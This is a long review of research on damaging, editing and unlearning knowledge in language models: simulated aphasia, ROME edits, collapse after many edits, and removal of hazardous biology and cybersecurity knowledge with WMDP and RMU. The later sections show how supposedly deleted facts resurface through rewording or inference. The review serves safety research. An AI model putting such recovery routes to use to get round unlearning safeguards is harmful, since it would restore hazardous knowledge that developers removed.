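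The averages give little sign of lost concepts either. In descriptions and stories, the average rate of semantic symptoms was 4.3% for damaged models and 4.4% for intact ones. Word-finding difficulty appeared in 0.3% of the damaged models' answers, compared with 22.2% of a sample of human transcripts, most of them from people with aphasia. Roll and colleagues warn that a vague answer does not imply that a model has lost the meanings of words.

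A shift towards common words could explain the vagueness. Two of the lesions made a model assign higher probabilities to the words in human transcripts. The researchers attribute this to the model's predictions concentrating on very common words, such as articles. "Thing" is also a common word, and Wang and Bagci's damaged models similarly shifted towards common answers.

The battery is not designed to detect the loss of specific concepts. One question asks which is an animal with a mane, out of a lion, a drum, a violin, a giraffe, a boot and a boat. A model that knew only which of these were animals would be right half the time by guessing between the lion and the giraffe. All the options would have to be animals for the question to test whether the model still knew what a lion was.

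### Searching for lesions that produce a chosen aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal would produce the symptoms of Broca's aphasia (halting, fragmentary speech), Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning) or aphasia of any type. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also gave it 259 examples of machine gibberish so that it would not classify a broken model's output as aphasic.

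For each of 11 models, the researchers removed each head on its own and ranked the heads by the probability that the classifier then gave to the target. They removed heads together in that order until the probability rose above 0.5, then restored those whose removal was unnecessary. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers. With 101 heads removed, one Llama model told the story of Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." However, the classifier also labelled "You have to ask for it!" as Broca's aphasia, although it is a complete sentence.

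A search this large might succeed even if no head had any special connection with aphasia. The largest model has 1,600 heads. If each lesion had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an answer that the classifier accepts, at least one of 1,600 independent lesions would succeed about 80% of the time, and the search also tried many combinations of heads. Real lesions are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The same classifier was also used both to guide the search and to decide whether it had succeeded, so 54 out of 66 is weak evidence of specialised heads.

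New prompts are a better test because the search could not have fitted the lesions to them. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts. The researchers also tried steering, which leaves the weights intact and adds to the model's activity the average difference between its responses to patients' and healthy people's transcripts. In seven models, steering produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions, so the prompts were not the problem.

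The lesions did broader damage instead. The lesioned models answered a median of 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. On multiple-choice questions about history and general facts, the probability of the correct letter fell to a median of about 41% of its original value (a drop of 0.89 in log-probability). The Broca and Wernicke lesions also overlapped. For the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and overall they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer more like Wernicke's too.

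### Targeted and random lesions of equal size

The study compared its search with eight other methods, but none of them removed the same number of heads purely at random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, did compare targeted lesions with random ones of equal size. They also chose the targets without using the test scores, which avoids the problem with searching.

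The researchers trained OLMoE and OLMo, a related model without experts, on transcripts of people with either Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. As the models trained, they measured how much each expert (or, in OLMo, each small group of feed-forward units) contributed to learning the transcripts. They then took the original models and randomized the weights of the 0.5% to 2% of experts or groups that had contributed most. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts. Finally, they gave the damaged models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored from 0 to 100.

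Targeted lesions lowered the scores more than random lesions of the same size did. This shows that the choice of experts mattered, but not that the targeted experts are related to aphasia. They may be the ones the model uses most for any English text, while some of the randomly chosen experts may have been barely active during the test. Selecting experts in the same way from healthy people's transcripts would help distinguish between these explanations.

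The evidence for two distinct types of impairment is also limited. In OLMo, the scores after Broca and Wernicke lesions converged as the damage grew. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster, but a lower total score could just mean a more severe impairment of the same kind. The clinical cut-off for aphasia, a score below 93.8, is not much help because the intact models scored only 93.97 to 94.82.

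In an earlier study, *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled OLMoE's experts one at a time to find which were important for judging grammar and which for judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. They report that the effects of lesioning the grammar experts resembled Broca's aphasia, and that the effects of lesioning the meaning experts resembled Wernicke's. But sentence similarity covers every subject, so the meaning experts do not necessarily hold knowledge of any particular subject.

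Lesions of the same size can also cause very different amounts of damage. Roll and colleagues removed the entire attention key matrix from each of the first 13 layers of a Gemma model, which cut its answers to about a tenth of their usual length. Removing the same number of weights at random left the length unchanged. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) therefore recommends comparing lesions that impair a model's general language ability equally, and varying the size of the lesions.

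Roll and colleagues paired attention and feed-forward lesions that changed the next-token predictions of two models by similar amounts. The symptoms within a pair still differed by a median of 28 percentage points. Some of that difference is chance. In a smaller check on one model, with fewer symptoms, attention and feed-forward lesions differed by an average of 17 points, while two random lesions of the same matrix differed by 13.5.

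### Comparing errors picture by picture

Picture naming allows a closer comparison with patients. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. They added noise to one of its 40 layers at a time, in 4,000 different settings, and sorted its answers into seven types, such as correct names, related words and made-up words. They then looked for settings that matched the results of 278 people with aphasia on a test of 175 pictures. For 79.5% of the patients, at least one setting matched the number of answers of each type to within the variation expected if the same person took the test twice.

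The matches also came from a search that had 4,000 chances to match seven numbers. Comparisons with simulated data indicated that the matches depended on how the error types occur together as well as on how common each type is. But a model can match the number of errors of each type while making them on entirely different pictures.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tested this by comparing LLaVA's errors with those of 88 patients, picture by picture. They predicted in advance that errors of meaning would occur on the same pictures in the model and the patients, but that errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", would not, because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. Six of eight response types tended to occur on the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two types they expected not to match,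 similar-sounding words and made-up words unlike the target, had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.08.

This is better evidence than matching totals, but it does not show that the damage removed similar knowledge. The correlations account for about 10–25% of the differences between pictures, and some of that could be because rare names are hard for both people and models.

The effects of damaging particular layers also vary between studies. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that in the first LLaVA study, damage to early layers stopped the model from answering, damage to middle layers caused errors of meaning, and damage to late layers produced made-up words. In the smaller text models that Roll and colleagues tested, made-up words came mostly from damage to the first half of the layers. The studies used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, so the pattern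 found in one model may not hold in another.

The LLaVA studies don't show whether a damaged model says "animal" when it can no longer say "cat", because they count both "dog" and the more general "animal" as semantic errors for a picture of a cat. The second study collected about 37 million naming attempts, and sorting its semantic errors by taxonomic level would provide the test that is missing for language models.

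### Losing one category

No published study appears to show convincingly that a lesion can remove a language model's knowledge of one category, such as animals, while sparing others, such as tools. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* comes fairly close, since it deleted the neurons most important for recognising concepts such as place names, but it mainly studied how the models recovered.

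In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time on average. "Tiger" and "hammer" are both nouns, so this result doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge of animals or tools.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined words with more than one meaning, such as "match" and "light". It removed GPT-2 neurons that responded to one meaning of a word and measured perplexity on sentences that used each meaning. Across 53 words, perplexity rose by 0.55 for the targeted meaning and fell by 0.10 for the other. Removing the same number of unselective neurons changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. This well-controlled comparison suggests that a lesion can affect one meaning more than another, but the effect is small, and one meaning of a word is far narrower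 than a category like animals.

Convincing evidence that a component specializes in one category of knowledge would require two lesions with opposite effects. Brain damage had such effects in two patients, JJ, who could still name animals but little else, and PS, who had the most trouble with animals. A single lesion could harm knowledge of animals more than knowledge of tools just because the animals were rarer or easier to confuse. The 2007 simulations of encephalitis produced a gap like this by adding noise throughout the network.

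## Changing or deleting a single piece of knowledge

"Specific" knowledge here means a single fact about one subject, such as that a pit bull is a dog. A developer may want to change only that fact in a model. But dogs bark and cats don't, so if the pit bull becomes a cat, some of its other properties should change too. Editing the fact tests how closely the model connects it with general knowledge about dogs and cats.

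### How ROME rewrites a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Memory Editing) in 2022. Newer methods have surpassed it, but many still follow its basic procedure. An edit might, for example, change the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome.

ROME uses causal tracing to find where the model retrieves the old fact. The researchers record the model's internal activity as it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". They run the prompt again with noise added to the tower's name, so that the model no longer answers "Paris". Then they restore the recorded activity one place at a time and see where this brings "Paris" back. The places that matter most are usually the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024)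 explains that ROME is based on the assumption that changing a single layer is enough to edit a fact.

Like other locate-then-edit methods, ROME then treats the layer's weight matrix as a lookup table. The editor averages the tower's key *k* over several prompts, searches for an output *v\** that makes the model answer "Rome", and replaces the old output *v* with this change to the weights:

Δ = (*v\** − *v*) (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

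Here *C* is the average of *k′k′*ᵀ over the keys *k′* that occur in ordinary text. This change disturbs the outputs for ordinary keys less, on average, than any other change that would write the new fact. If *C* were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the simpler one from the first section.

The calculation doesn't include the consequences of the new fact, such as that the tower is now in Italy and no longer overlooks the Seine. But the key represents the tower itself, so the edit can affect answers to other questions about it. Only testing can show whether those answers change correctly.

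### Turning a pit bull into a cat

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) edited a model to move a subject from one category to another, then checked whether the model gave it the new category's properties. The data set has 164 subjects (such as the Labrador), 41 categories (such as dogs) and 183 properties (such as barking). The categories belong to six broad groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. Moving each subject to every other category in its group gave 976 edits. A Labrador could become a cat but not a car, so the edits changed a subject's basic-level category (such as dog) but not its superordinate category (such as animal).

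The researchers edited Llama-2 7B using ROME, ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, and a prompt that changes no weights but begins "Imagine that a pit bull was a kind of cat". They then asked 11,120 multiple-choice questions, of which 9,168 concerned properties that the edits had not mentioned. Nineteen people answered 1,900 similar questions after the same instruction to imagine.

| Correct answers | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
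| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | Not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay the same | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Fine-tuning changed the category label and little else, since guessing would get about 25% of the property questions right. ROME and the prompt transferred some properties. If scores are rescaled so that guessing gets 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%, ROME drops from 43% to 24%, the prompt from 47% to 29%, and people from 86% to 81%. Powell and colleagues describe people as nearly twice as accurate as the best editing method, but after this correction people score almost three times as high. The correction is rough because the wrong options included the subject's old property, which is also why the unedited model scored well below chance.

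Some of ROME's errors came from the 22% of edits that did not change the category. If those edits left the properties as they were in the unedited model, the successful edits would have scored about 51%. So even when an edit changed a pit bull's category to cat, about half of the new properties would have been missing.

Dogs and cats are both mammals, so a model unaffected by the edit would still get questions like those in the last row right. The unedited model already scored 78% on them, so the high scores in that row are not evidence of transfer. They do show that ROME removed hardly any of the properties that the subjects' old and new categories shared. The hub model of semantic dementia also kept shared features better than distinctive ones, but the damage to it was random, whereas these edits were meant to change only the distinctive features.

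Powell and colleagues also report that atypical subjects are easier to edit. After ROME edits, the model got the properties that should change right 45% of the time for atypical subjects and 40% for typical ones. The unedited model already had a two-point gap, so the edits added only about three points. The comparison is also mainly between more and less familiar names, since the "typical" ones, such as Labrador, appear about ten times as often in the Dolma text collection as the "atypical" ones, such as Pekingese.

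### Category membership and resemblance

TAXI's scoring assumes that a thing's category determines its properties. People do not always reason this way. In 1998, Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) looked for the same tendency in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because the property is invented, the models could not have memorised the answer. Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. The other half consisted of a category and something outside it, which could be very similar to it or very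 different. The researchers measured similarity using people's choices of the odd one out among three things. By this measure, bees resemble the average bird more than penguins do.

The models answered 79–85% of these questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so category membership affected their answers. Resemblance also had an effect. The models were more likely to answer "yes" when the two things were alike, for both members and non-members of the category.

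To test whether the models represent category membership separately from resemblance, the researchers looked for a component of the models' activity that encoded whether something belongs to a category, and copied it from one prompt into another. Copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and chairs, for example, should change the answer from "no" to "yes". At the best location in each model, these swaps had the intended effect 80–85% of the time, but this fell to 63–67% when the test contained only dissimilar members and similar non-members. The component evidently encoded resemblance as well as membership. The models' own mistakes on these pairs would also lower the figure, but such mistakes are further evidence that resemblance matters.

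This may be why the edits in TAXI were only partly successful. After an editor changes the pit bull's category to "cat", the model would still represent the pit bull as similar to other dogs, which would make it more likely to answer that pit bulls bark. Rodriguez and colleagues did not edit their models, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, a better edit would teach the model more than one sentence. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that puts the new fact in a background story and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Models learned better from stories than from bare statements with every data set and training method in the comparison, and their scores on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, did not fall.

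### What many edits destroy

One edit does little visible harm, but keeping a model up to date would take thousands. Gupta and colleagues made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated this with four sets of facts. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, facts about related subjects, and performance on ordinary language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

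Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier edits and its ability to do any of the tasks, and further edits stopped working. Such "disabling" edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

Specific facts and general abilities declined together and then collapsed together, which is not the order in which JL lost his knowledge. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that after a series of edits by methods that change the weights, a model with 4 billion parameters did considerably better on the last quarter of the edits than on the first quarter. The new facts were all of the same kind, so the difference depended on their age rather than on how specific they were.

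In some models, general ability even seems to disappear before the edited facts, though the evidence doesn't show that those facts were still usable. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with several methods. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, while the success rate for edits stayed at 100%. An edit usually counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, which can be true of a ruined model even if it would never write either answer.

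It is hard to predict which editing method will ruin a model. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, lowered one Qwen model's MMLU score only from 62.75% to 60.5%. AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect unrelated knowledge, lowered the same model's score to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports the reverse for Llama models after up to 100 medical edits. AlphaEdit preserved most of their abilities, while MEMIT reduced their scores on general trivia and school mathematics to zero.

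Editing can also cause a loss without changing a model's MMLU score. Anand made 1,000 edits with one fine-tuning method, using settings gentle enough that the score did not change. But the edited model became worse at choosing when to follow a document that contradicted its own memory, even on unedited facts. Its accuracy when answering from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59% to 47%. Adding random noise of matched size to the weights had almost no effect on how well the model's confidence separated its right decisions from its wrong ones, so the harm came from the edits and not merely from changing the weights.

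### Why general abilities collapse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tested Llama 3 over the course of 2,000 MEMIT edits. Edit success and scores on general language tasks held up for about 1,000 edits, then fell together to almost nothing. To explain this, the researchers separated the weight matrices into patterns of different strengths, like those in the linear network, where the strongest patterns lasted longest under damage and retraining. In Llama 3, the strongest patterns also seemed to matter most for general abilities, but they were the most fragile.

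The evidence for both points has weaknesses. Keeping only the strongest patterns, which together made up 5% of total strength, preserved 62.6% of the original performance, but most tasks were choices between two answers, so guessing could account for much of that. To test fragility, the researchers divided the patterns into ten groups of equal total strength and added the same amount of noise to each group. The group with the strongest patterns had the fewest patterns, so each pattern in it received more noise.

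Their attempt to prevent the collapse is more convincing. They filtered every edit to remove the part that would alter the strongest patterns. MEMIT broke down quickly on a set of question-and-answer facts without the filter, but with it, 83% of the edits still held after 10,000 had been made. Much of the damage must therefore come from edits disturbing these patterns, which don't need to change for the model to store a new fact.

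Models that keep facts in lookup tables can also keep most of their general abilities through many factual edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only selected table entries and penalises large changes to those the model uses for many texts. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

### Which facts suffer from an edit

None of these experiments sorted the lost facts by taxonomic level, so they cannot show whether repeated edits destroy knowledge of "robin" before knowledge of "animal". The closest result in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) is that older editing methods deteriorated over 4,000 edits with either of two types of knowledge.

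*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) edited 13 models at three levels, called "root", "intermediate" and "leaf". These levels are kinds of question about a single fact, such as the discovery of the DNA double helix, not ranks in a taxonomy, so the study tests level less directly than it appears to. Leaf-level changes needed the fewest examples and came close to perfect accuracy, while root-level changes had a lower maximum accuracy. But the paper treats the year of the DNA discovery as a root-level question in one place and a leaf-level fact in another. It also contradicts itself about whether unwanted changes spread more from the higher levels or the lower ones.

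Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of familiarity more clearly in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They fine-tuned four models on false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, then checked facts up to five steps away in a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata. Over a third of the answers that had been correct before fine-tuning became wrong. Surprisingly, in all four models, answers that many facts in the network share, such as the United States, were more likely to become wrong than answers that few share.

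Wang and Bagci found that common answers survive general damage longer than rare ones. Both studies looked at how popular the answer was, so confusing popular subjects with popular answers cannot explain this disagreement. But they measured popularity differently, and the number of facts sharing an answer had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how often that answer occurs in Wikipedia. The type of question may also matter, because popular answers are often countries and obscure ones are often people or companies, and the study did not compare popular and obscure answers within one type of question.

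The difference may also be real. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some popular facts change because they interfere directly with learning the new fact. Random noise doesn't suppress any particular answer, but a model learning that France's capital is Lyon has to suppress "Paris", which is the right answer to many other questions. If so, popular facts are more resistant to random damage but more vulnerable to edits to related facts. The researchers reduced the harm by making the model rehearse a few unrelated facts during the update. Facts with popular answers worked best, lowering the share of lost answers in one model from 80% to 68%.

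### Deleting a fact

Overwriting a fact does not delete the old one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that the original facts remain encoded after ROME edits. The edits work largely through "overattention", in which the model's attention focuses too heavily on certain words and keeps the old answer from surfacing. Neuropsychologists would call this an access deficit rather than a storage deficit. The researchers used a few edits to train a filter that switches off a small number of weights, and it also restored the original answers for edits it had not been trained on.

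Unlearning is meant to go further and leave the model with no answer. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods by asking about the deleted facts in new ways. If a model has forgotten that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, it should not be able to name William's father. It also should not be able to give the birthday of "Prince Charles's son", which takes one step of inference. The table shows how much the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model overlapped with the correct ones and includes, for comparison, a model that had not trained on the deleted facts.

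| Question | Without training on the facts | After unlearning, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter facts, original wording | 40% | 85–100% |
| Harry Potter facts, reworded | 36% | 82–97% |
| General facts, relation reversed | 50% | 81–96% |
| General facts, one step of inference | 49% | 80–99% |

The methods clearly failed to delete reworded versions of the Harry Potter facts and inferences from them, but they hardly deleted the facts in their original wording either. The researchers had adjusted the training to preserve other knowledge, which limited how strongly it changed the model. These averages therefore do not show that a thorough deletion would affect only the exact wording.

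One model was supposed to forget that an invented author wrote French literature. When researchers asked for his best-known genre, it answered "travelogue", but when they reworded the question, it answered "French literature". They also found that after unlearning, the first token of a correct answer could still rank high in the middle layers. Their own method scrambles the subject's name during training to stop the model from looking up the fact. This made the model forget more than most of the other methods did, but its answers to the one-step questions still overlapped with the correct ones by 84%.

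### Why a deleted fact can come back

Even after a fact has been removed in every wording, a model may be able to infer it from other knowledge it retains. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Harry Potter books in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. If a developer deletes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, the model can still infer it from the facts that Arthur is their father and Molly is their mother, together with the general rule that children of the same parents are siblings.

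Deleting the general rule would block the inference, but the model could no longer work out who is related in any other family. The developer therefore has to remove other specific facts. The model can infer the answer through Arthur or through Molly, and each inference depends on two facts. Removing one fact from each pair blocks both inferences.

To choose between them, the researchers add up the model's confidence in the facts each set would delete, and pick the set with the lowest total that still blocks every route. This set is called a minimum cut. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.70 that he is Ginny's, 0.95 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.80 that she is Ginny's. The minimum cut removes Ginny's two links, which total 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50. Deleting one fact this way also removes two harmless facts about Ginny's parents, while those about Ron's parents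 remain.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of the routes. The researchers asked the model about people connected to the target, read further names from its internal activity, and used another model to check which chains of facts supported the conclusion. They tried this on the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting routes. The table gives the results for one of their five unlearning methods, which also trains the model on a retain set. The score for blocked routes runs from 0 to 1, and "nearby" facts lie within three steps of a target but do not support it.

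| Model | Deleted facts | Blocked routes | Nearby answers unchanged | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 75% |
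| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 76% |

In Qwen, the minimum cut blocked most routes and spared most nearby facts, but in Gemma it left many routes open. When unlearning did harm, it mainly damaged other specific facts about the same fictional world and hardly changed general academic knowledge. Long series of edits, however, can destroy general abilities.

The score for blocked routes measures how far the model has lost confidence in the supporting facts or answers them wrongly. It doesn't test whether the model can still infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so a model that gets everything about the Weasleys wrong would get the maximum score. Something close to this happened when the researchers reversed training on the targets and all their supporting facts in Gemma. The model scored 1.00, but none of its nearby answers stayed the same, and its accuracy on a reasoning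 test fell from 81% to zero.

The task also becomes harder with more targets. With minimum cuts in Qwen, the average score over the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. One likely reason is that the search missed more of the routes to the additional facts. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject, such as the dangerous parts of virology, would have to target far more than 200 facts.

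## Removing a hazardous field of knowledge

To remove dangerous virology from a model while keeping the rest of biology, developers train it on sample texts and rely on the effect spreading to facts the samples leave out. Here, "specific" knowledge means knowledge of a narrow subject. The effect has to spread through the dangerous part of virology without reaching harmless virology and medicine, which are closely related.

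Most methods combine the two aims of unlearning in a sum of two losses:

*L* = *F* + α*R*.

*F* falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, *R* falls as the model's behaviour on the retain set gets closer to the original, and α sets the weight given to preservation. Neighbouring subjects missing from the retain set are most at risk of being lost. For example, texts about harmless and dangerous viruses share much of their vocabulary and probably produce similar activity inside the model.

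### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the standard test for this kind of unlearning, along with a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The published test has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the researchers limited the questions to knowledge that leads up to it or borders on it. They withheld another 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, one of the models tested, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

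RMU scrambles the model's activity when it reads dangerous text. The researchers choose one layer and a random direction *u*. They then train the model so that the layer's activity *h* moves towards a large vector *cu* on forget texts and stays at its original value *h*₀ on retain texts:

*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖².

Only the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it change. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers that the test questions were based on. The researchers had also collected harmless biology papers as a retain set, but they used general Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better with it. As a result, hardly anything in the training helped preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

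The table shows how much of each model's ability remained, with scores rescaled so that guessing (25%) counts as zero. The virology and college subjects come from MMLU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous biology | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| Virology | 3% | 0% | 37% |
| College biology | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| Computer security | 50% | 36% | 60% |
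| College computer science | 96% | 84% | 108% |
| Hazardous chemistry (not a target) | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| All of MMLU | 97% | 96% | 97% |

Zephyr and Yi lost even more of their ordinary virology than of their hazardous biology, but kept most of their college biology. They also kept their hazardous chemistry, because the forget set contained no chemistry. The losses therefore depended on the subject of the forget set and hardly at all on how dangerous the knowledge was. The models did lose narrow knowledge before broad knowledge, but they lost virology as a whole rather than just its dangerous part.

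This loss barely shows in the overall MMLU score, which covers 57 subjects. If Zephyr had got worse only at virology and computer security, its average over the subjects would have fallen by 0.8 percentage points, compared with the 1.0-point drop in the published score.

Three older methods did worse on Zephyr. After the same correction, LLMU left 89% of the hazardous biology but only 60% of the MMLU ability, and SSD left 65% of the hazardous biology and 47% of the MMLU ability. Both methods therefore removed a larger share of broad knowledge than of the target knowledge. SCRUB left 49% of the hazardous biology and 79% of the MMLU ability, but the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards.

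RMU is also less precise with some other fields. When the researchers used it to remove law from Zephyr, the model kept 9% of its ability in law and only 26% in jurisprudence, which was supposed to stay. When they removed economics, it kept 79% of its ability in econometrics. When they removed physics, it lost more than half of its ability in mathematics, as its score fell from 34.6%, less than 10 points above guessing, to 29.2%. The researchers describe this drop as a small variation.

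### What goes into the forget set

Nothing has fully replaced WMDP or RMU. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses WMDP, with MMLU as the knowledge to keep, and recent comparisons still include RMU. However, WMDP is flawed because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

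Newer methods include ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and RR (Representation Rerouting, also called circuit breaking), which pushes the activity on forget texts at right angles to its original direction. How well they work depends heavily on the forget set. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, gave several methods four different forget sets for hazardous biology. These are the shares of ability that a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters kept after RR, again corrected for guessing:

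| Forget set | Hazardous biology | College biology | College medicine | All of MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers chosen by experts | 7% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Key facts listed by another model | 29% | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| Textbook chapters written by another model | 16% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Passages picked out of general text collections | 29% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Training with the experts' papers removed the narrow knowledge and left the broad knowledge intact. With passages from general collections, the model lost all its measurable college biology but kept some of the hazardous biology. It may still have known the college biology, because the training may have disrupted how it handled academic multiple-choice questions in general. It still wrote answers to trivia questions and school mathematics problems nearly as well as before.

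RR with the experts' papers worked less well in Llama 3 than in Mistral, leaving only 66% of college biology and 47% of college medicine. RMU, by contrast, preserved more of these subjects in Llama 3 (97% and 85%) than in Mistral (74% and 59%). The study did not report scores for virology, which lost the most in the original RMU experiments.

Part of the problem is that a request to forget can be broad or narrow. Xu, Du and colleagues (*From Domains to Instances*, 2026) distinguish domain-level forgetting, which covers everything about a subject such as the Harry Potter books, from instance-level forgetting, which covers particular statements such as Ron's age. They argue that in both cases the ideal forget set includes other ways of expressing the same information, even if these never appeared in the training text. Their system prompts the model to generate such texts, on the theory that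 its own output best reflects what it has learned.

For single statements about invented authors, adding rewordings improved forgetting with all five methods and changed the general usefulness score by at most 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. Removing a whole domain damaged other knowledge much more. The researchers tried five methods on the Harry Potter books, each with three forget sets. A model retrained without the books scored 74.5 on questions about material it should keep, while the 15 unlearned models scored between 0 and 20.8. The unlearned models also had less knowledge of Harry Potter than the retrained model, so the methods had removed too much of both the targeted knowledge and the knowledge they should have kept.

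The results for hazardous biology were better but uneven. After RMU with texts Llama 3 had written, the model kept 3% of its hazardous biology knowledge and 97% of its ability on MMLU. With the experts' papers, it kept 7% and 88%. With ELM, however, the model's own texts lowered its MMLU score more than the papers did. Xu and colleagues tested retained knowledge only with MMLU as a whole and school mathematics, so the loss in neighbouring subjects is unknown.

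### Forgetting songs and books

A forget set can damage other knowledge even when it contains exactly the right text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could be made to stop reciting 50 chosen songs and books while still reciting others, so the target was exact wording rather than a dangerous subject. A passage counted as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned the next 100 a probability of at least 0.001.

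The researchers built forget sets by searching large text collections for material related to the requested works. As a stress test, they also built one from the passages used in the evaluation. The table shows what each model lost after unlearning with a method called SimNPO. The search columns show results for forget sets found by a BM25 search of pretraining text, and the last two columns show changes in percentage points after training on the exact evaluation passages.

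| Model | Search: requested works | Search: other works | Exact passages: requested works | Exact passages: other works | Facts about the works | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39% | 38% | 96% | 85% | −6.1 | −7.4 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 43% | 31% | 100% | 97% | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 51% | 100% | 100% | −5.7 | −10.4 |
| Nemotron-9B | 15% | 15% | 100% | 80% | −1.2 | −9.6 |
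| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 2% | 100% | 83% | −21.9 | −3.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1% | 3% | 100% | 72% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

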